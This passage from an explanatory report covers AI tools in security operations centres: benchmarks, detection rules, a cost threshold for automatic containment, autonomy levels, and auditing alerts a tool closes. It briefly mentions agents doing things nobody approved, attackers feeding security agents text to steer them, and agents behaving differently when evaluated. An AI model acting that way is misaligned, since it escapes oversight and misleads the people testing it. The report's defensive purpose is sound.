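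Some of the gain probably comes from the lookups rather than the order of the steps. When the researchers asked GPT-5.1 how to respond to LockBit ransomware, the open-ended prompt produced generic advice about isolating machines and checking backups, but with the workflow the model retrieved and used a government advisory on LockBit.

CYBERTEAM and the Cyber Defense Benchmark also cover different parts of hunting. CYBERTEAM's material comes from threat reports and vulnerability databases, so someone has already noticed the attack and described it. A model that does well on it may help form a hypothesis or plan a response. But the tasks don't require the model to learn what is normal in one company or find a few suspicious logins among thousands of routine ones.

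Meng and colleagues also altered the texts the models read. Random typing errors in 10% of the text lowered scores by less than 5%, but rewording that subtly changed the meaning lowered them much more, even with the workflow. This somewhat supports the worry about deception, although the misleading text came from a paraphrasing program, not an attacker.

### Turning a finding into a rule

Writing the detection rule has the clearest test of success of any part of hunting, because anyone can run the rule on recorded attacks and see what it matches. *CTI-REALM* (Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 50 such tasks at Microsoft. The researchers staged attacks based on 37 published threat reports and detection references. For each task, the agent received a description of the behaviour to detect, then had to find the relevant report, explore the logs, and write a Sigma rule and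 a working query.

The rule and query counted for 65% of the agent's score, and the steps towards them, such as choosing the right logs, counted for the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.637 out of 1, the best of 16 model configurations. It earned about 76% of the points for the steps but only 57% of those for the rule and query. The top score rose to 0.685 after Microsoft's *CTI-REALM*, a blog post on the benchmark, added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

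Scores varied greatly by type of attack. The models averaged 0.585 for attacks on Linux computers but 0.282 for attacks on cloud accounts, where an agent had to connect records from several sources. There were only eight cloud tasks, all of them hard, while many of the Linux tasks involved a single step. The gap may therefore reflect the length of the attacks more than the cloud setting.

Chakraborty and colleagues also gave a small model, GPT-5-Mini, human-written notes on the workflow, useful queries and common patterns. Its score rose from 0.371 to 0.432, closing a third of the gap to the full GPT-5. This is further evidence that experts can write down part of what they know in a form a model can use.

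But the logs covered only one to three days, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not test detection against a long record of normal activity. A rule can catch the staged attack and still raise hundreds of false alarms in a real company. Microsoft recommends that a person review rules before deployment.

Davaslioglu and Kompella (2026), in *Sigma-Hunter*, trained a small model on 3,635 published Sigma rules and compared it with general-purpose models. Several of the general-purpose models wrote correctly formatted rules that would have detected the attack poorly. Such a rule might name a field that the organisation's logs don't contain, or match so broadly that it flags ordinary work. The researchers therefore want an analyst to check each draft against the local logs, run it on past records and add exceptions before it goes live.

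Programs can do much of this checking. MITRE (2026), the organisation behind ATT&CK, has released a calculator that scores Sigma rules on their precision, robustness and coverage of an attack's variants. Once a rule is in place, the SIEM runs it without anyone having to think of the hypothesis again. Engineers can also translate the rule for other SIEMs.

The rule still needs updating when the organisation changes. If the company in the example buys a third backup machine, the rule will raise a benign trigger every night until somebody adds an exception. A hunter interviewed by Badva and colleagues complained that log formats often change, so detections written for last year's logs no longer fit. A rule that stops matching for this reason raises no alert, which can look like an absence of attacks.

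The hunter's original query can't become an alerting rule, because it would have raised 212 alerts in a month for one attack. But the hunt follows a clear procedure, and someone can look up the explanation for most of the results, so it is a good candidate for the kind of hunt that Cisco Talos would let an agent lead. The agent could run the query every month, match the results to change tickets and pass the unexplained ones to a person. The hunter should also check a sample of the results that the agent matched to tickets, since an intruder may have chosen the week of a server move so that a ticket would seem to explain the activity.

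## Containment: when a tool may act before a person approves

The hunter who found the backup account in use on a marketing employee's laptop passed the case to the incident handlers. They could isolate the laptop, which would interrupt one person's work that afternoon. They could disable the backup account, which would stop that night's backups of 300 servers. Or they could disconnect the finance server, which might stop the company from paying anyone. Each action would hinder the intruder, but the harm from a mistake ranges from trivial to serious. Whether a tool may act without approval therefore depends on the action as well as on the quality of the tool.

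### What the common actions cost

The table lists common containment actions, roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Action | Likely harm if there was no attack | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Block an outside network address | Little, unless many services share the address | Remove the block |
| Quarantine an email or file | Someone waits for a message, or a program stops working | Release it |
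| End an account's sessions | The user has to log in again | Nothing to undo |
| Isolate a laptop | One person can't work normally | Release it from the security console |
| Disable an employee's account | One person can't work on any device | Re-enable it |
| Disable a service account | Every program that uses it fails, perhaps without anyone noticing at first | Re-enable it and rerun the failed jobs |
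| Isolate a server | Everyone who depends on the server is affected | Release it and check the systems that lost contact |
| Shut down a production server | A business service stops, and the evidence in memory is lost | Restart and test it, which may take hours; the evidence is gone |

How much a containment action disrupts the organisation depends on the circumstances. Isolating a payroll server causes little disruption in the middle of the month but a great deal on the day before payday. Blocking an address causes little disruption unless it belongs to the company that processes the organisation's card payments.

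Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) suggests judging the risk of automating an action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Reach, impact, criticality and reversibility mostly determine how much harm a mistake would do. Predictability matters because nobody can estimate that harm if they can't foresee the action's effects.

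### A threshold for acting at once

Suppose that *p* is the probability that an attack is real, *C* is the cost of acting when there is no attack, and *D* is the extra damage an intruder would do while the tool waited for a person. Acting at once has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*, and waiting has an expected cost of *pD*. Acting at once is cheaper if *pD* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to:

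*p* > *C* / (*C* + *D*)

The formula omits the disruption from containing a real attack because the team would have to contain the attack eventually. It also assumes that the person would decide correctly and that immediate action would prevent all of *D*.

The first two rows below use the same *D* for a laptop and a payment server. The other rows change one figure. All the amounts are invented.

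| Case | *C* | *D* | Act at once if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | $500 | $50,000 | 1% |
| Payment server | $400,000 | $50,000 | 89% |
| Payment server, quick to restore | $25,000 | $50,000 | 33% |
| Payment server, with much more to steal | $400,000 | $2,000,000 | 17% |
| Laptop, with an analyst who answers in minutes | $500 | $500 | 50% |

A tool should isolate a laptop even if it estimates only a 5% chance that the laptop is compromised, but at 80% for a payment server it should leave the server running and wake someone up. The organisation can lower the threshold for isolating the server automatically by reducing the harm a mistake would do, for example by practising a quick restoration.

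The fourth row shows the risk of banning all automatic action on critical servers. Interrupting these servers is damaging, but they may also hold what the intruder came for.

The last row shows that the right setting can depend on the time of day. If damage mounts at $5,000 an hour, waiting ten hours for the morning shift costs $50,000, while waiting six minutes for an analyst who is already at work costs $500. It could be reasonable to let the same tool isolate laptops on slight evidence at night but require approval during the day.

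A smaller action may also be better than either full containment or waiting. Suppose the tool estimates a 30% chance that an intruder controls the payment server. Shutting the server down has an expected cost of $280,000, and waiting has an expected cost of $15,000. If the tool could block only the server's unusual outside connections, the block might cost $2,000 if there were no intruder and prevent $30,000 of the $50,000 in damage if there were one. Its expected cost would be $7,400, about half that of waiting.

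### Where the formula breaks

The formula needs a probability, but a tool's stated confidence may not match how often it is right. Suppose a tool says it is 95% sure about attacks on payment servers but is right only 70% of the time. If it shuts a server down, the expected cost is $120,000, compared with $35,000 for waiting. The same overconfidence would do no harm in the laptop case, because 70% and 95% are both far above 1%. Calibration therefore matters most for expensive actions, but teams see these least often and so have the fewest past cases to check the tool against.

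The costs are uncertain too, especially *D*, because nobody knows at the start what the intruder wants. If *D* could be anything from $10,000 to $1 million, the threshold for the laptop lies between 0.05% and 5%, so a tool with moderately good evidence should isolate it whatever the value of *D* in that range. The threshold for the payment server lies between 29% and 98%, so the decision depends heavily on *D*. This is a better reason to involve a person than a general belief in human judgment. The person may not know *D* either, but can find out what the server does that day and has the authority to take the risk.

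The formula also treats each action separately, although a tool's mistakes often come in groups. The hypothetical triage tool in the first section flagged 9 attacks and 1,000 harmless alerts out of 100,000. If it isolated a different laptop for each flag, it would nearly break even, because its mistakes would cost $500,000 and it would prevent $450,000 of damage. But at the supercomputing centre's rate of alerts, it would cut off about 250 people a day. The help desk could not keep up, so each mistake would cost more than $500, and staff would soon demand that someone switch the tool off.

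A single error can also affect every machine at once. If a routine software update resembles malware, a tool may isolate every laptop that has the update within minutes. One defence is a cap, such as ten laptops an hour, after which the tool needs a person's approval. INFORMS (2026) recommends "circuit breakers" that stop an AI agent when its behaviour departs from the expected pattern. But ransomware also affects many computers within minutes, and that is when mass isolation would help most. When the tool reaches the cap, it should therefore alert someone who can approve isolating the whole group in one step.

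An intruder can also exploit a low threshold, for example by creating a few suspicious logins in administrators' names so that the tool disables their accounts. In *Security teams can give AI more room to act* (Gibson, 2026), Sasha Slankamenac, an architect at the software company Dariel, predicts that attackers will feed security agents text meant to push them towards a particular action. A team can exempt a few emergency administrator accounts from automatic action, but it must then watch them closely because they are more valuable to an intruder.

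Finally, the formula ignores the risk of alerting the intruder. Isolating one laptop may warn an intruder who controls five other machines, and the team then loses the chance to watch what the intruder does on them.

### The case for speed

The argument for letting tools act first became stronger during 2026. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported on 24 November that the NCSC had observed many more AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers use "agentic offensive frameworks", software in which AI agents run hacking tools. These frameworks were originally designed for authorised tests of an organisation's defences. According to the NCSC, they work faster than people without them, search exhaustively, learn immediately from failures and cost little to run. Artex, the framework drawing most attention, was reportedly used in an October incident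 at the European Commission.

This change was recent. When Martin reported on the NCSC's views in September, software makers had been issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks.

Martin's article gives no timings, but Matt Bromiley, an incident responder who also teaches for SANS, has described an intrusion he worked on that began with a malicious software package. The intruder went from exploring the network to moving between computers within minutes. In Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks*, Bromiley said this stage is usually slow and manual, which gives defenders time to catch up. The team suspected that AI had written the intruder's scripts but had no proof.

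A faster intruder raises *D* in the formula. An analyst who answers in six minutes prevents nearly all the damage if it builds up over ten hours. But if the intruder finishes in five minutes, the answer comes too late to prevent any of it, and the threshold for isolating the laptop falls from 50% back to 1%, however good the analyst is.

Slow responses also give ordinary intruders more time. In the database break-in at the supercomputing centre, a tool that isolated the server on the first alert would have saved nearly three and a half hours. But many of the centre's harmless scanners set off similar alerts, so a tool that acted on every such alert would also have cut off a lot of legitimate machines.

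NCSC also found that the new frameworks are noisy, so defenders can detect them fairly easily, though later versions may be stealthier. None of the weaknesses they exploit are new, and ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything NCSC has seen. An organisation with unprotected passwords and unpatched servers would probably gain more from fixing them than from buying a tool that reacts faster.

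NCSC is also doubtful about autonomous defence. In *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026), Dave Chismon, NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, quotes a maxim that all offensive problems are technical and all defensive problems are political. An attacker's tool gets a clear signal when it succeeds, because the malware runs and connects back. As Martin summarises the argument, defence often has no such signal, and defenders act on the live systems they are trying to protect. A bad firewall rule can cause the same outage as an attack, but the board can hold the defenders responsible for it. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each action and answer for it.

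This is convincing for the payment server but less so for the laptop, because wrongly isolating one laptop does far less harm than an attack that stops the company. People can also weigh a whole class of actions in advance and take responsibility for the policy. Slankamenac prefers this arrangement because even when a company automates an entire investigation, the response may still wait for one person to click. In Gibson's article, Slankamenac wants business leaders to decide which processes nobody may interrupt and which can tolerate immediate action, accepting that "maybe one or two percent" of actions will be mistakes, though this figure is assumed rather than measured.

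NCSC's own plans suggest that it objects more to today's tools than to autonomous defence itself. It is building Cyber Shield, a system in which AI agents would find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure. It also plans to publish a research agenda on making autonomous defence safe. For now, Chismon recommends low-risk uses, such as summarising threat intelligence for analysts.

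### Automatic containment in use

Some products already contain attacks before a person approves. Microsoft's documentation describes automatic attack disruption, a feature of its Defender security software. The feature combines signals from computers, accounts, email and cloud applications into one incident, identifies the devices and accounts the attacker seems to control, and contains them. It can cut a device off from other devices or suspend an account. An administrator can reverse these actions and exempt particular devices or accounts beforehand. Microsoft introduced the feature in 2022, before vendors were selling language-model agents for this work.

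SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026) reported in July that the security company's new agent acts on its own to contain "high-confidence identity threats", which involve stolen or misused accounts, in Microsoft 365 and Google's equivalent. Such threats are a sensible place to start automating containment because someone can re-enable an employee's account in seconds, but disabling the account of an administrator or a program could do much more harm.

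Microsoft also describes its feature as relying on high-confidence signals, but a customer can't tell from that phrase how often the product is wrong. The customer could ask how many of the last 1,000 automatic actions somebody reversed, and how long the affected people waited for the reversal. Reversals are a fairly good measure of mistakes here, because most people who lose access to their computer complain. The main exception is an account that only programs use, such as one that runs backups, because its failure may go unnoticed until somebody needs a backup.

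Some independent evidence on how often automated tools act wrongly comes from systems that follow fixed rules. At the supercomputing centre, roughly two in five alerts that led to automatic blocking were benign triggers. Many of those blocks probably did little harm because they often stopped an outside scanner rather than a colleague, but the same error rate would be intolerable in a tool that disabled staff accounts.

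The evidence on AI tools is less direct. *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites a practitioner on Reddit whose team had replaced its SOAR platform with a workflow run by a language model. The practitioner said the team spent nearly four times as much effort correcting the model as dealing with incidents, but it's unclear how many of the corrections concerned containment. Public reports are also a poor guide to how often tools isolate the wrong machine, because such a mistake usually ends as a help-desk ticket that nobody outside the company sees.

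The best-known failure of unattended security software happened on 19 July 2024 and did not involve an AI decision. The security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to the rules its software used to detect suspicious behaviour on customers' Windows computers. According to CrowdStrike's analysis, the software received 20 pieces of data, tried to read a 21st and crashed Windows. A bug in an automatic check had let the fault through. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed, and the failure grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and banks.

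The case shows how quickly security software can cause harm when it has deep access to millions of machines and a change reaches all of them at once. CrowdStrike has since released such updates in stages. The case is not evidence of how well AI judges whether a computer is under attack, because no tool had judged that those computers were.

It also shows that undoing an action can take far longer than the action itself. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many computers crashed every time they started and could not download the correction, so someone had to repair each one by hand. An action can be reversed quickly only if the means of reversing it still works afterwards. A well-designed isolation feature therefore leaves the laptop connected to the security console, so that an administrator can release it remotely. If a tool disables the account the administrator needs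 for this, or blocks the console's address, a mistaken isolation takes much longer to undo.

### How much authority teams grant

Practitioners use AI widely but seldom let it contain attacks. Nath and colleagues analysed 892 Reddit posts about language models in security work, written between December 2022 and September 2025. Of the 139 posts about using them for triage and incident response, five described AI handling routine threats fully autonomously. In one, a self-described head of security said the team's system isolated computers and disabled suspicious accounts on its own. Most of the others described an assistant that analysts consult or a tool whose proposals a person approves.

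Of 47 opinions about letting the tools work autonomously, 41 were negative. One contributor advised treating the tool like an intern who gathers information and alerts someone but touches nothing critical. Nath and colleagues attribute this caution to doubts about reliability, on which 55 of 58 opinions were negative. Many of these critics had tried the tools and seen them make things up.

Use of the tools grew anyway. Among posts in which the writer said whether they had adopted them, the share reporting active use rose from 27% in the year to September 2024 to 58% in the following eleven months. People were evidently willing to rely on a model to write scripts and reports without letting it disconnect anything.

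The evidence comes from Reddit posts rather than a survey of security teams. The researchers could not verify who wrote the posts, and the five that describe autonomous containment do not show how many organisations had it. Reddit users also tend to be keener on new technology than the profession as a whole. The posts stop in September 2025, so they describe experience with much weaker models than those now on sale.

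The more recent 2026 SANS AI Survey covered 536 IT and security professionals. Help Net Security reports that 78% now actively use AI in their security strategy, compared with half the year before. But 63% see significant shortcomings in how AI detects or responds to threats, a clear increase on the previous year. AI guidance had misdirected two-thirds of them at least once in the past year, and 9% more than twenty times. Some of the increase in complaints may come from greater use.

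Bromiley says practitioners are comfortable letting AI classify threats or rank weaknesses but much less comfortable letting it confirm that an attack is real. Automatic containment requires that confirmation only for disruptive actions. A team that would isolate a laptop at a 5% chance of attack could reasonably let the tool do it automatically and have people determine what happened.

November's figures show more autonomy, but in investigation rather than containment. Kelly (2026), in *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*, reports a Dropzone AI survey in which 39% of respondents used AI in full production and 39% used it for autonomous investigations. Dropzone sells such a product, so it has an interest in showing wide adoption. An agent may be allowed to investigate on its own but not to isolate anything, so the figure for autonomous investigations does not show how many teams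 allow automatic containment.

The same survey found that organisations never investigate 55% of their alerts. If an agent doesn't decide what to do about those alerts, no one does, and *D* is whatever an intruder can do before someone notices by other means.

### Levels of autonomy

Teams need a way to write down what a tool may do. Mohsin and colleagues propose five levels, adapted from a standard for self-driving cars.

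| Level | Who acts | Their examples of containment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Analysts do everything | An analyst blocks an address or isolates a computer by hand |
| 1 | The tool recommends and an analyst decides | An analyst resets a password on the tool's advice |
| 2 | The tool prepares an action and waits for approval | The tool waits before isolating a critical server |
| 3 | The tool acts while analysts supervise and handle exceptions | The tool blocks addresses and isolates infected computers |
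| 4 | The tool runs the whole response and people audit it | The tool contains ransomware and begins recovery |

The important change for containment is between Level 2 and Level 3, when the tool no longer waits for a person's approval before acting. People use labels such as "on the loop" loosely, so a contract should state what the tool does until someone responds.

Mohsin and colleagues also calculate the level of autonomy as 1 − (weighted complexity + weighted risk) × (1 − trust), with each quantity scaled from 0 to 1. A tool gets less autonomy when the task is complex and risky, and more when the tool is trusted. Blocking a known malicious address scores between 0.8 and 1, while investigating an attack on a previously unknown flaw scores between 0.1 and 0.3.

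The formula captures a sensible tendency, but it is a poor basis for decisions. If trust is 1, autonomy is 1, even for the riskiest action. Trust increases with the quality of a tool's explanations as well as its record, but the analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial missed many attacks despite having an explanation for every verdict. The formula also leaves out the harm a delay can cause, so it gives the same autonomy whether an analyst could answer in six minutes or ten hours.

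The levels are more useful when a team assigns them to individual actions instead of to a whole tool. The same agent might isolate laptops (Level 3), ask before isolating servers (Level 2), and only recommend shutting down the payment system (Level 1). The team could then raise or lower one action's level without changing the others.

### What official guidance asks for, and what approval adds

NIST does not require a person to approve every containment action. The examples that accompany its Cybersecurity Framework include both automatic containment by security software and containment that responders choose manually. Its incident response guidance leaves each organisation to define in its policy who has authority over what. The Australian-led guidance of May 2025 on SIEM and SOAR platforms treats automated response as a way to complement human responders, not replace them.

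In 2026, NCSC and its counterparts in Australia, Canada, the US and New Zealand warned that problems are harder to spot when an AI agent acts faster than people can review, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. In August, NCSC issued interim advice after several incidents in which AI systems had done things nobody had approved. Heaton's *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (2026) summarises the advice as first deciding how much autonomy an agent needs, then matching the strength of the controls to it, without relying on safety features built into the model. MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026) reports that NCSC also wants organisations to keep the ability to shut an agent down.

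Shutting down a containment agent doesn't release the laptops it has isolated or re-enable the accounts it has disabled. Besides a way to stop the agent, the team needs a list of everything the agent has changed, stored where it can't alter the list, and an account that the agent can't disable, with permission to reverse those changes.

INFORMS recommends deciding in advance which actions need human confirmation, "calibrated to consequence and reversibility, not convenience". The formula is one way to do this, but so far it has assumed that the person always decides correctly. If the person stops only a share *r* of the tool's wrong actions, waiting saves only *rC* when there is no attack, and the threshold for acting at once becomes *rC* / (*rC* + *D*).

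| Wrong actions the approver stops | Threshold for the payment server |
|---|---|
| All | 89% |
| Half | 80% |
| One in ten | 44% |
| None | 0% |

In the last row, the person agrees to everything, so approval adds only delay. The organisation would lose nothing by letting the tool act at once, but it would still make expensive mistakes. It would be better to make the approver more effective. An approver who sees only "server compromised, isolate?" at three in the morning can do little except agree. The request should also state the evidence, what the server does, who will lose access and how to undo the action. For the payment server, the request should go to someone who knows what an outage would cost, or can quickly reach someone who does.

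The policy also has to cover what happens when nobody answers. For a laptop, the tool can act immediately, or after a few minutes if an analyst is on duty. For a payment server, the tool should not treat silence as approval. It could take the smaller step of blocking the unusual outside connections, then call each person on the list in turn until somebody decides whether to shut the server down.

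## Testing a tool and auditing what it closes

How much a tool can safely do alone depends on how often it is wrong about an organisation's own alerts, which the organisation has to measure itself. It can start by running the tool silently beside its analysts, comparing the tool's decisions with theirs, and planting known attacks to test it. It can then let the tool make one kind of reversible decision, audit the results, and expand or withdraw the tool's authority based on the findings.

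Official guidance supports a slow start. ASD's ACSC's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which NCSC and its counterparts in four other countries published in May 2026, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would keep agents out of most SOC work, because logs are sensitive and a wrongly closed attack can cause serious damage. TechInformed reads it as advice on where to begin before expanding an agent's autonomy, and Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* notes that the agencies also recommend deploying agents gradually. Many teams are less methodical. According to Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey* (2026), 79% of SOCs use AI tools but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow.

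### Running the tool silently

In a silent run, the tool receives the same alerts as the analysts and saves a verdict that they can't see. It needs only read-only access to records. Banstola and colleagues restricted their university agent this way, so a bad run wasted an investigation but could not damage the systems the SOC relied on.

The team compares the two sets of decisions to learn how many alerts the tool would escalate, how often it fails to finish, and which types of alert it judges differently from the analysts. A third person should settle the disagreements without knowing which verdict came from the tool, because the analyst will sometimes be wrong.

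The comparison can't reveal an attack that the tool and the analyst both dismissed. Analysts under pressure are also an inconsistent standard. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* describes them starting to skim alerts by severity or suppress whole types. A silent run also contains few attacks. At the supercomputing centre's base rate of one in 10,000, four weeks with 10,000 alerts a week would include about four attacks.

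Elastic sells a triage agent that doesn't close alerts automatically unless the customer turns that feature on. It suggests that customers first let the agent add notes and tags to alerts, then compare the results with what their analysts would do. This order is sensible, but an analyst who has read the agent's note no longer gives an independent opinion. Similarly, Banstola's analysts kept the agent's verdict on 67% of tickets, but that figure doesn't measure its accuracy, because they had read its draft first and had chosen which tickets to give it.

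### Planting known attacks

To measure the missed-attack rate directly, the team needs to test the tool on a known number of attacks. It can replay the logs of a past intrusion with new dates and names, or ask a colleague to carry out a harmless version of an attack on real systems.

A few such tests can expose a serious weakness but can't rule one out. If the tool catches all of 30 planted attacks, its missed-attack rate could still be nearly 10%. If it misses three of the 30, the rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 27%. These figures assume 30 different attacks, because 30 copies of one attack would show little more than how the tool handles that attack.

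A good agent may also find the ticket that authorised the test and correctly close the alert as harmless, which defeats the test. The team should therefore keep the authorisation where neither the tool nor the analysts will see it, and tell someone about the test who can step in before anyone shuts down a server. ASD's ACSC warns that agents may change their behaviour when they are under evaluation. Realistic account names and unpredictable timing make a test harder to recognise, but planted attacks still can't show how the tool would handle a method that nobody on the team has thought of.

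### Granting one kind of decision

If the tool does well, the team can let it close one type of alert, or take one containment action that someone can undo in seconds, such as ending an account's sessions. Complaints and reversals will reveal most of the containment mistakes, but the team can reverse a wrong closure only if someone discovers it while the logs still exist. A company that keeps its logs for 30 days can't properly audit a closure from two months ago.

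*Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a tool that can close alerts on its own at Sophos, a security company that monitors its customers' systems. The tool is a statistical classifier that learns from how analysts handled similar alerts. In six months of live use, it processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them before an analyst saw them. To check the classifier, Sophos sent analysts some of the alerts it would have closed, as ordinary work. From this sample, the researchers estimated that it wrongly closed 1.36% of the alerts that deserved investigation, or less than one a week for each customer.

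In all but two cases, the same security event had set off other alerts that the classifier handled correctly, so analysts still had a lead. In the other two, analysts had mislabeled alerts and the classifier had learned from the mistake. Sophos also keeps the classifier's own closures out of its training data. Otherwise each wrong closure would become an example of a harmless alert and make further wrong closures more likely.

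Another security company, Expel, uses a classifier to close alerts about user accounts. In *How we built this*, Chen, McLaughlin and colleagues (2025) explain that Expel still sends analysts a random subset of the alerts the classifier labels benign. Fixed rules also send an alert to a person, regardless of how the classifier labels it, when a mistake could do too much harm. They don't report how often the classifier misses attacks, but a SOC could copy both safeguards.

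### How many closures to check

Suppose a tool closes 10,000 alerts a week, and reviewers check a random 300 and find no missed attacks. If a share *q* of the closures are missed attacks, the probability that *n* random reviews include none is (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which is about 5% when *q* is 1% and *n* is 300. The clean sample is therefore good evidence that the rate is below about 1%, but the rate could still be just under that, which would mean nearly 100 missed attacks in the week.

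A shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of clean reviews. The table's figures hold if a review takes ten minutes and reviewers recognise every missed attack.

| Random closures reviewed, none a missed attack | The true rate could still be about | Missed attacks per 10,000 closures | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 | 17 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 100 | 50 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 | 167 hours |
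| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 500 hours |

If all the reviews come from the same week's 10,000 closures, about 2,600 are enough for the last row, because the reviewers have checked more than a quarter of them. A team that can't spare a dozen people for a week could spread 3,000 reviews over ten weeks. But it would learn only the average rate for those weeks, and it might not notice if the tool suddenly got worse in the ninth.

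These numbers are much larger than in fields where failure is common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a proposal for checking whether researchers understand work done by AI, calculates that 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure if a quarter of cases fail. For the same chance, about 460 audits are needed if 1% of cases fail, and about 4,600 if 0.1% fail.

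A sample of 300 closed alerts may contain no missed attacks even when the tool misses them at a realistic rate. Tsegai and colleagues counted 99.3% of the alerts that AIDA closed in ALERT-BENCH as harmless. If 0.7% of a SOC's closures were missed attacks, a random sample of 300 would contain none about one time in eight.

An audit of closures also doesn't measure the missed-attack rate, which depends on how many attacks the tool caught. Suppose the tool correctly escalated 40 attacks in the week when 300 reviews found nothing. It could still have missed 100, or 71% of all 140. After 3,000 clean reviews, it could have missed 10 of 50, or 20%. When attacks are very rare, even the larger audit is likely to miss them. If the week's 10,000 alerts included a single attack, a tool that closed every alert would miss it, and 3,000 random reviews would fail to find it 70% of the time. The team therefore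 needs to test the tool with planted attacks as well as audit its closures.

### Which closures to check, and how

Reviewers will find more errors if they look where errors are likely. Suppose the 10,000 closures include 20 missed attacks, and 15 of these are among 500 closures that involve administrator accounts or followed searches that returned nothing. A random sample of 300 from all the closures would have a 45% chance of containing at least one missed attack. A random sample of 300 from the risky group would contain about nine missed attacks.

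But the team can't apply that result to the other closures. Nine errors in 300 is 3%, which would suggest 300 missed attacks in the week instead of 20. The team may also be wrong about what is risky, in which case a targeted audit would repeatedly miss the same attacks as the tool. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* therefore recommends choosing some cases by risk and some at random, and using the random ones to track whether things are getting better or worse.

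Sophos gives each type of alert an equal share of its sample, so that rare types get checked too. The results then need to be weighted by the number of closures of each type. If one type has 9,000 closures with no errors and another has 1,000 with a 2% error rate, reviewers who check 150 of each will find about three errors in 300, or 1%, but the true rate is 20 in 10,000, or 0.2%. Turcotte and colleagues don't report their sample size or weighting, so outsiders can't tell how precise the 1.36% is.

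Reviewers also make mistakes. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) simulates analysts who recognise 90% of the attacks they review. When they review all of a system's alerts instead of about an eighth, false alarms fall from 12.6% to 0.7%, but the share of attacks still flagged after review falls from 97.1% to 88.5%, because the analysts dismiss some real ones. Reviewing alerts the tool has already closed can't lose attacks this way, but each error a reviewer overlooks makes the tool look better than it is.

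Hiding the tool's verdict reduces this problem. In Microsoft's phishing trial, analysts who saw the agent's verdict missed 46% of the attacks it had cleared, while analysts without the agent missed 17%. If reviewers did equally badly in an audit, a clean sample of 300 would be consistent with an error rate as high as 1.8% when they saw the verdict and 1.2% when they didn't. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 5,500 clean reviews with the verdict visible and 3,600 with it hidden.

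If reviewers know that the tool closed everything in the audit, they know its verdicts even when the screen hides them. The team should mix the sample into the ordinary queue, as Sophos does, and add a few planted attacks to measure how many the reviewers themselves miss.

The team should also decide beforehand what result would justify giving the tool more authority. If 1% of its closures were missed attacks, a weekly sample of 300 closures would have only a 5% chance of containing none, but the chance of at least one such clean week in 20 would be 63%. A manager who expands the tool's authority after the first clean week may therefore be rewarding luck. If the audit finds a serious error, the team can immediately stop automatic closing for that type of alert and recheck similar closures from recent weeks.

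### Why public scores transfer poorly

All this takes more work than reading a published score. SentinelLABS's *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)* argues that such scores don't measure what defenders need. SentinelLABS is the research arm of SentinelOne, which sells security software and competes with Microsoft, and one of the four benchmarks the paper criticises is Microsoft's ExCyTIn-Bench. But most of the paper's points are easy to verify from the benchmarks' own descriptions.

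ExCyTIn-Bench covers eight attacks on one fictional company with tidy logs. Meta's CyberSOCEval asks multiple-choice questions about malware records and threat reports, and CTIBench, from the Rochester Institute of Technology, is much like a certification exam. All three tests supply the question, and the two exam-style ones also supply the evidence. SentinelLABS thinks the hardest part of the job is deciding what to ask and which data to fetch. Meta's CyberSecEval 3 mostly measures the harm a model could do. None of the four measures how quickly a team detects or contains an attack.

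SentinelLABS also objects that language models write many of the questions or grade the answers, and that these models sometimes come from the company whose products are being tested. A developer could tune a model to score well with such a grader. The article's summary overstates the problem in saying that all current benchmarks use models to evaluate models. As the article itself explains, CyberSOCEval uses models to help write questions but scores the answers with an ordinary program. The best ExCyTIn-Bench score the article reports, 0.368, is also out of date, since Claude Opus 4.5 has reached 0.606.

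Newer tests address some of these criticisms. ALERT-BENCH makes the agent find its own evidence, and APTInvestBench varies the logs. But no public test can include a buyer's staff, software, change tickets and habits, which determine what is normal for that buyer.

The missed-attack rate also depends on the mix of attacks. AIDA missed only 3 of the 220 alerts from two noisy attacks on a web server, but four of the other five attack alerts. If a company's attack alerts were split evenly between these two groups, and AIDA missed the same share of each, its missed-attack rate would rise from 3.1% to about 41%. Five alerts are too few to make that figure a reliable prediction, but the example shows how far a score can move without any change in the tool.

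Vendors' figures need the same scrutiny, starting with what they measure. Rapid7 has described 99.93% as the accuracy of its automatic triage, but a product page calls it a "benign alert closure rate" (Rapid7, 2025). That could mean the share of harmless alerts that the tool closes or the share of its closures that are harmless, and neither is the same as accuracy or the share of attacks it misses.

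A public score can still help a buyer discard weak products. To choose among the rest, the buyer can replay its own past alerts through each one, including those from every real incident it has on record.

### Letting a model grade the reports

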